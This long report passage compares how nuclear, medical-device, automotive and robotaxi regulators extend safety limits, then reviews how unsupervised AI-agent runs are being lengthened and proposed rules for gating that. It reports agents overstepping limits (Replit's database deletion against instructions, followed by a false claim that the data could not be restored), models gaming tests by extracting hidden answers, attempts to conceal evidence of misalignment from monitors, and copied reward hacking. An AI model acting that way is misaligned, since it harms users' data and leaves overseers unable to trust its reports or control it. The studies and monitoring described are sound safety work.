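Nuclear plants also extend the time a safety system may go without a test, and they do this more often than they extend their licences. An emergency pump is idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. Suppose faults appear at a constant rate of λ per hour and the plant tests the pump every T hours. On average, a fault will appear halfway through the interval, leaving the pump broken for about T/2 hours until the test. The pump is therefore unavailable for about λT/2 of the time, and doubling the interval doubles that share.

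The effect is larger for a pair of pumps that back each other up. If they fail independently and the plant tests both at the same time, the chance that both are broken averages (λT)²/3, so doubling the interval quadruples that chance.

Longer test intervals also have safety benefits. Each test wears the equipment a little, and technicians can leave it in the wrong state afterwards. When the Three Mile Island accident began in 1979, valves that should have been open to let emergency water reach the steam generators were closed, probably because nobody had reopened them after a test two days earlier.

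Under the pre-approved method, the plant's engineers look at the equipment's test history and the manufacturer's advice, then calculate how much the longer interval would add to the risk of an accident. They also add up the effect of all extensions so far, which the eight questions don't require. A panel of the plant's own experts reviews the case. After the extension, the plant monitors the equipment and shortens the interval again if it performs badly. The NRC approves the method once for each plant and does not review each new interval.

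The method uses two measures of risk. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year that badly damage the reactor's fuel, and large early release frequency is the expected number per year that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets the thresholds for a permanent change.

| Increase per reactor per year | Core damage | Large early release |
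|---|---|---|
| Very small, normally acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Small, acceptable if the plant's total risk is low enough | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in a million |
| Not normally acceptable | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million |

"Low enough" means that the total yearly chance is less than about one in 10,000 for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release.

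Suppose, using invented figures, that a pump develops a fault once per 100,000 hours. An emergency that requires the pump happens once in 100 years, and when the pump fails, the other systems fail to protect the fuel one time in 100. Multiplying the three chances gives the pump's contribution to the risk.

| Test interval | Pump unavailable | Added core-damage risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (current) | 0.37% | None |
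| 2 months | 0.73% | 0.37 in a million |
| 3 months | 1.10% | 0.73 in a million |
| 6 months | 2.19% | 1.83 in a million |

The plant could move to three months and stay in the "very small" range. Six months would be acceptable only if the plant's total risk were low enough. Both conclusions assume that the fault rate stays constant in months that no test has yet covered, which is why the later monitoring matters.

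Regulatory Guide 1.177 covers the related question of how long a plant may run with a safety system out of service. For one such period, the added chance of core damage should be below one in a million, and the added chance of a large early release below one in 10 million. If taking a pump out raises the core-damage risk by 30 in a million per year, seven days without it add about 0.58 in a million, which is within the core-damage limit. Fourteen days add about 1.15 in a million, which is acceptable only if the plant takes extra precautions.

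### A proposal to put a number on "minimal"

In July 2026 the NRC proposed allowing the same kind of arithmetic for only the first two of the eight questions, on how often accidents and malfunctions happen. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let a plant use small changes in the two risk measures to show that an increase in frequency is no more than minimal. The NRC would have to have accepted the plant's risk model for an earlier application, the model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the plant would still have to preserve its safety margins and layers of protection.

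The NRC declined to allow this when it last rewrote the rule in 1999, but left open the possibility of allowing it once the methods had matured. It now argues that a calculated threshold would make decisions more consistent, and that risk models can reveal weaknesses that older methods miss. The consistency argument is strong because "minimal" is so vague. But the accuracy of a calculated increase of one in a million depends on the model used to produce it.

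A second proposal would relax the eighth question. A plant could change its calculation methods without asking the NRC, provided that the NRC had approved its programme for checking them. The NRC would then examine how the plant decides that a model is trustworthy, instead of the model itself. The NRC reasons that computing has improved enormously, and that under the current rule a plant with a better tool may keep using the old one to avoid an amendment. Such a programme could cover changes like Edison's switch between computer programs. Each method would still need its own approved checking process, because the NRC thinks a single generic one would not suit such different calculations.

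The proposal came from a presidential order to overhaul the NRC's rules, and the agency estimates that the whole package would save up to $1.86 billion. Comments closed on 31 August 2026, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman aimed to have the commission review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

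### Change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves changes to medical devices that use AI before developers make them. Without this advance approval, a developer who retrains the software would often need to submit a new application for each significant change. Since December 2022, US law has let developers include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

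Under the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, a plan for changing the software should have three parts. The first describes each planned change specifically. The second is a protocol that covers what data the developer will use, how it will retrain the software, the tests and their pass marks, and how it will release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes could interact.

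For a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the plan might let the developer retrain it for a new make of scanner if the retrained version still finds at least 90% of strokes on a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The developer could not release an update under the plan if it found only 88%.

The plans help developers improve a program's performance within a limit, but offer little help with loosening the limit. A plan can't normally give the program a new intended use, such as looking for tumours. Letting the program send results straight to patients without a doctor's check would probably change its intended use too. The FDA also wants a plan to contain a limited number of changes that the developer can verify. A change that isn't in the plan, or one made without following the protocol, generally needs the usual review, as does a significant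 change to the plan itself.

The law also prevents a series of small updates from becoming the new starting point for comparison. Makers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to existing ones. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before any of the planned changes.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

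The European Union's AI Act combines screening with advance approval. Before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applications, the system must pass a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

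Human oversight is one of those requirements, so an unplanned cut in supervision could count as a substantial modification even if the software stayed the same. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in the first assessment and in the technical documents don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider therefore writes the list of planned changes, and has an obvious reason to word it broadly. It also judges whether those changes are safe and later decides whether a new change was on the list.

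As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, so a company can keep running such a system without an assessment under the Act until it makes that kind of change.

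### From 60 to 130 km/h

In Europe and many other countries, United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that steer, brake and keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. A carmaker that modifies an approved type of car must notify the authority that approved it, and the authority decides whether the change needs more tests. Because carmakers don't make that decision themselves, the rule avoids the main weakness of the nuclear screen. This is practical partly because there are far fewer car types than pumps and valves.

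The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a maximum speed of 60 km/h, which in practice limited its use to traffic jams. In June 2022 the UN forum responsible for it raised the maximum to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, with effect from January 2023. There was no long public record of cars driving themselves at 60 km/h by then, since Germany had approved the first such system, from Mercedes-Benz, only in December 2021.

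Several assumptions are harder to satisfy at 130 km/h than at 60. The car normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over, and in ten seconds it travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h, so its sensors have to detect obstacles much further ahead. A crash at 130 km/h involves 4.7 times as much energy as one at 60.

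But 130 km/h is the maximum, and each maker still has to show through audits, track tests and road tests that its own system is safe at the speed it requests. Mercedes asked for a lower speed and got approval in Germany for 95 km/h in December 2024. The regulators raised the legal limit in one large step and left safety to be proven in each approval. That is defensible as long as the approval authorities are strict, but outsiders can't easily check whether they are because makers rarely publish their test results.

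### Permits for driverless cars

California widens the limits in smaller steps. A company first gets a permit from the state's motor vehicle department to test with a driver in the car, then one to test without a driver, and finally one for public use. Each permit names the roads, speeds, times of day and weather in which the cars may run, and the company has to apply again to expand those limits. A second agency decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Each permit acts as a gate of the kind researchers have proposed for AI agents.

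In April 2025 the department proposed that ordinary cars should complete at least 50,000 test miles at each testing stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would support an upper bound on the crash rate of one per 17,000 miles or so. That much testing may be enough to find a badly flawed system, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths, because the bound is more than 5,000 times the US road death rate per mile.

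California can also take permits back. In August 2023 it let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk, but it made her injuries worse because the software did not recognise that she was underneath. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

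### Taking the monitors out of robotaxis

Texas had no such stages when Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. An employee sat in the passenger seat of each car and could stop it. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without an employee on board. A 2025 state law requires companies to get authorisation for driverless commercial services, but that requirement had not yet taken effect, so Tesla decided for itself whether to remove the employees.

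Tesla published little evidence that bears on the decision. Its safety statistics mostly compare crashes in customers' cars, where a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so they don't show how the software performs alone. Tesla had to report robotaxi crashes to the federal road-safety regulator but asked for its descriptions of them to stay confidential, so a reader could count the crashes but not tell whether a monitor had prevented a worse one.

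Waymo, which began carrying the public in driverless cars in Phoenix in 2020, published much more. In 2025 its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for the company, and human crash rates are hard to estimate because people don't report every minor collision. The distance is also well short of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed to assess fatal crashes. Even so, the comparison provides direct evidence about cars without monitors, which supervised driving can't provide.

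The record also had to support driverless service in new places. Waymo removed the human specialists from its cars in Miami in November 2025, after testing there, but most of the 56.7 million miles were driven in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

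## How are unsupervised runs of AI agents being extended now?

Tesla decided for itself when to remove the safety monitors from its robotaxis. People who use AI agents make similar decisions, often by changing a single setting. An unsupervised run is a period in which an agent acts without a person approving or watching each step. Most of these runs are still short, but some now last for days.

An agent works in a loop. A program gives a language model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or an email account. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next request. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools or reaches a limit someone has set.

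There are usually four such limits. A time limit ends the run after a set number of hours or steps. Permissions determine which files, accounts and commands the agent can use, and a budget caps how much computing it can use. Approval prompts pause the run until a person agrees to an action. Switching off these prompts reduces supervision, and widening permissions gives the agent more authority or a new environment. Raising the budget can lengthen a run even when the time limit stays the same, which is easy to overlook.

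### How long people leave Claude Code alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest turns grew much more than the median did. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

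The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that users were probably also building trust and trying bigger tasks. If so, many people were letting their agent run longer because it had worked well for them so far, even though it had barely changed.

Users also required approval less often as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can set it to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

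### More selective supervision, or habit?

Anthropic thinks the figures show that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because refusing is enough. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong, which suits a long task better than approving hundreds of small steps. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

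The same figures are consistent with automation complacency. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder stresses that they grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Many interruptions were not about mistakes. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply such context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

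People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude made the estimates and sometimes counted a person who wasn't there.

Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing how many mistakes users missed, which the study doesn't measure. Nine interruptions in 100 turns could mean that users caught nine bad turns out of ten, or nine out of 30. The study also compares different people, and those who reached 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it and may have been more trusting from the start. Both explanations are probably true of some users, but the 9% figure is weak evidence that supervision works.

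People also have more time to form habits. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In March 2026, it said that users accept 93% of approval prompts. That may be reasonable, since most actions are harmless, but it means users have to spot the rare harmful ones, which people do badly. The same month, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode", in which a second model makes most of these decisions for the user.

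### Runs that last for days

The turn lengths come from interactive sessions with a person, so they leave out the longest runs. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic saying in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours, building a chat application similar to Slack.

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a longer project in which he had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini mostly left the agents alone, but he had put a lot of work into the tests, because agents with poor tests would solve the wrong problem. He ran them in an isolated environment, away from his own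 files. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter checks.

Each session started fresh from the code and notes that earlier sessions had left, so it is debatable whether the project was one two-week run or 2,000 short ones. A company that limits only session length would not have limited this project at all.

OpenAI's researchers extend their agents' work mainly by running several at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* values the median researcher's use in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, up 62% from September. A Russian news report on the same figures, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agent working time grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, or about 46 hours of agent work for each day a researcher works. By mid-October, over two thirds of the researchers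 were running at least four agents at once. Running this many agents in parallel uses up a confidence horizon quickly, even if no single run gets longer.

### What METR's task lengths measure

People often cite METR's "time horizon" as evidence that agents can work alone for longer. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025). METR pays skilled programmers to do software tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% horizon is the human working time at which the agent's chance of success is 50%. It was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time.

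METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At the 50% horizon, an agent fails as often as it succeeds, so the horizon doesn't guarantee reliability.

Both points weaken one of Anthropic's arguments. In its Claude Code study, Anthropic compared METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It warned that the figures are not directly comparable, but still took them as a sign that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. But if the agent works seven times as fast as a person, it can do a five-hour task in about 42 minutes. And few people would want to leave an agent alone with a task that it has an even chance of getting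 wrong.

The newest models can finish much longer tasks. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models do worse when success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

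Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, and 31 of them took people eight hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also found that correcting one modelling mistake in the calculation lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

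Equal proportional gains in time horizon can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Cheating can make a measured time horizon almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these measurements robust.

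### From a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

Leaving an agent unsupervised requires a success rate above 50%. If the agent fails at a constant rate per hour of human task time, its chance of completing a task of t hours is 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Setting this chance to 0.8 gives t = h × log(0.8)/log(0.5), or about 0.32h, so a 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours.

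METR also gets an 80% horizon from its own curve, which doesn't assume a constant failure rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces both figures from METR's data file.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.1 hours |
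| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, less than a third of the constant-rate prediction. This gap alone proves little because the 12-hour estimate of the model's 50% horizon is so uncertain. If the true 50% horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the prediction would be 1.7 hours, which is within the interval for the 80% horizon. But all six models fall short of the prediction, although METR used largely the same tasks for each, so the six results are not fully independent.

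The likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore fail at some short tasks while completing many long ones. Zhao's argument about pooling easy and hard tasks applies here, so the shortfall doesn't show that an agent's failure rate falls during a run. Knowing whether an agent has repeatedly succeeded at one kind of task may be more useful than knowing how long the task takes a person.

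Neither curve is much help for estimating time horizons at high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a METR-style curve through the 50% and 80% points gives about 20 seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Agents do worse in everyday work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research is at most a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

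He is probably right about the level, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The trend is harder to judge because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and may hand over harder ones as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, the success rate on the longer tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

### What changes as a run gets longer

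An early mistake can spoil the later steps of a run. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on a computer, to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before. Checking that the folder existed before moving any files would have prevented this.

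Agents can also lose their instructions. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run reaches that limit, the program running the agent replaces older text with a summary. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that this caused a problem when she connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She had told it to suggest deletions but not to act until she agreed, which had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent started deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer.

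Yue's clean record came from a different environment, and although she was watching the agent herself, she had no stop button within reach. Anyone assessing the test inbox would have had to ask how much email the agent could read before its instructions were at risk.

An agent's surroundings can also change during a run. An agent that reads a price list on Friday may still be using that version on Monday, after a colleague has updated the list. A person in the same office would probably hear about the change, but an agent has to reread the list, and nothing prompts it to do so unless somebody has built in a check.

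Long runs also produce more than people can review. If a careful programmer reads 300 lines of code an hour, reading Carlini's compiler would take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, while the agents wrote it in two weeks. Reviewers have to rely on tests and samples, which may miss a fault that nobody thought to test for.

### Damage from broad permissions

In the best-known incident, in July 2025, an agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was on the ninth day of building an application with the agent and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent also produced a false message that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate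 test databases from live ones.

Anthropic has described similar events among its own engineers. One agent deleted shared copies of code after misinterpreting an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

Time limits would have done little in most of these cases, because the damage took seconds or minutes. Lemkin, Gupta and Yue had each given an agent the ability to delete things they cared about, with an instruction as the main protection. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions are irreversible. At that rate, a short task would probably include none, but a run of 1,000 actions would include about eight.

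People tend to publish accounts like these after dramatic incidents, so the accounts don't show how often agents cause damage. Companies that monitor their agents can see more. METR reports that OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company found attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions). METR saw the detection as a good sign about the monitoring, but warned that a future model with fewer visible problems might only be better at hiding them. Models often recognise when they are being tested, so test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

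### Agents checking other agents

Because people can't review everything, developers increasingly have one AI system check another. Claude Code's auto mode is a simple example. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it let 17% through. That is much better than approving everything automatically and may be worse than an attentive person would do, but 52 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

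*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

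Each team had eight programming agents and a manager agent that divided up the work. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two other models. But in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company that tested its team on one task would have learned little about how the team would perform on the other.

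Reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programming agent its own reviewer, having the programming agents review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three, telling the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change any part of it.

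The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to find the patients it would have harmed. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

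The explanation is plausible but not settled. The researchers used an AI model to classify the agents' behaviour and told it each run's result beforehand, which may have influenced it despite instructions to rely on quotations. The link was also weaker for the recommender, and all the models came from Anthropic. The finding about reviewers is more directly useful for a risk assessment, because someone who counted each reviewing agent as a separate layer of protection would have overestimated the safety of these teams.

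A reviewer can also catch nearly every violation without stopping the behaviour from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code to trick it, and the instructions forbade this. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

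In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, and the cheat they saw was nearly always labeled as rejected. The rejected code showed them how to pass the test. Hiding rejected work from other agents might therefore help more than a better reviewer, though Vaid did not test this.

Warnings from other agents limited cheating fairly well. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six others, 30% were cheating three rounds after the first planted cheat appeared, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. But warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite them.

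The effect can also last into later work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated on 39%. Starting a new session therefore removed most of the difference, much as restarting a Patriot battery reset its clock.

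All of these tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages probably don't apply to ordinary work. The percentages also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company that changes its model or the way its agents share work would have to test again whether its agents copy cheats.

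## What review should come before an AI agent's unsupervised run is extended?

A company can usually lengthen an agent's run by changing a setting, and the software doesn't require anyone to review the old risk assessment first. In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed rules for this decision. They broadly agree that an agent should be given more freedom when the evidence supports it and lose it when the evidence gets worse, but they differ on what evidence should count.

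### Promotion by correction rate

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) treats each of an agent's skills separately. The agent starts by only observing. Next, a person reviews all of its drafts, and later approves its outputs before they take effect. At the top tier, the person steps in only for exceptions.

Promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of recent outputs that a person had to correct. This rate must be below a set maximum and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the organisation has a validated quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then record an approval, because the agent can't promote itself. Demotion happens automatically, without approval, if the correction rate climbs too high or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar.

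Measuring the correction rate takes little extra work when people are already reviewing the outputs, but the rate also falls when reviewers stop checking carefully, as Weber and Taneja acknowledge. They recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. Planting errors matters most at the top tier, where people look at few outputs and so correct few, however bad the rest are. On a literal reading of the rule, an agent that never needed correcting would also never qualify for promotion, because its correction rate can't fall below zero.

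### Authority that depends on current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that the agent's owner set a ceiling on its authority. A separate control program would then decide what the agent may currently do within that ceiling, counting only evidence that is valid and applies to present conditions.

Suppose a company tested a trading agent in calm markets. If the market crashes, the test results no longer apply, even though the agent hasn't changed, so the company might cut the agent's trading limit or require human approval. An update to the agent's model, memory or tools could also mean that the results no longer apply.

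The program also numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and its authority shrinks before the order leaves the queue, the program refuses the order until the agent gets new approval under version 42. This is useful for long runs because an approval from the first hour may be out of date by the tenth.

The method suits time limits quite well, since someone can attach the condition "tested only on runs of up to two hours" to a test result. But like the US nuclear rule for licence renewal, it misses unwritten assumptions.

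### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at ExxonMobil. Reviewers rate an agent's capability on a five-level scale, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they move down a level and ask again.

The company has deployed two agents with less autonomy than they are capable of handling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could carry out whole workflows alone, but a person approves consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data. The other answers engineers' questions about oil-field equipment. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is down the well.

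Because of this separation, an agent's ability to finish a week-long task doesn't by itself justify leaving it alone for a week. But the levels are defined by the person's role and the scope of the work, not by hours, so a move from 2 to 12 hours might leave an agent at the same level and trigger no new decision. Zheng and colleagues do limit the length of reasoning. The components of both agents work in short chains, typically three or four steps in the data agent, because language models are less reliable over longer ones.

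### Evidence gates and trial runs

A gate is a decision point where an extension needs stated evidence before it takes effect. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) propose gates for programming agents at five levels, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. For example, before agents may build on each other's work, at least 95% of the tasks they report as complete should have been independently checked. An agent would automatically lose its level if its figures got worse, perhaps after a model update.

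Current practice falls far short of that target. Khan and Kumar K S analysed 45 sessions that one developer ran with a programming agent. Only 42% of the to-dos that the agent marked complete after editing code had a check in between. About 23% of code-editing episodes ended with no check after the last edit. The developer may have tested some of that work by hand, which would not appear in the logs. But the software recorded only that a check had run, so some of the checked work may have failed its check.

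*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes trial runs for agents that map disasters from satellite images. The agent first works through past emergencies, and people compare its maps with the ones analysts delivered at the time. It then runs in "shadow", handling live events without releasing anything. After that, its maps go through normal quality control. The trials need to be as long as the intended work. On one benchmark, the best of five agents scored 7 percentage points below a reference solution on tasks that required two or three tool uses, and 56 points below it on tasks that required 11 or more.

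In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) also describe stages of growing autonomy. They illustrate these with an email agent, which they did not evaluate. The other proposals have had some testing, but little of it concerns the rule for extending autonomy.

| Proposal | What its designers tested | Did they test the extension rule? |
|---|---|---|
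| Weber and Taneja | Output quality on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, scored by another AI model | No |
| Shajari | Scripted scenarios with a simulated stockbroker | Yes, including cutting and restoring authority |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two agents in use at one company | They applied it, but give no error rates |
| Khan and Kumar K S | Logs from one developer | No |
| Angelidis and colleagues | Published results from 12 benchmark studies | No |

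Nobody has compared incidents at companies with and without such a rule, so the case for one rests mostly on other industries, such as aviation, where airlines had to earn longer diversion times.

### When developers' own rules call for a new evaluation

Model developers also have rules about when to reassess risk. Their safety frameworks address catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and mostly apply to a model regardless of how a customer uses it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 developers and finds that most define dangerous capability levels and compare test results with them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around such levels.

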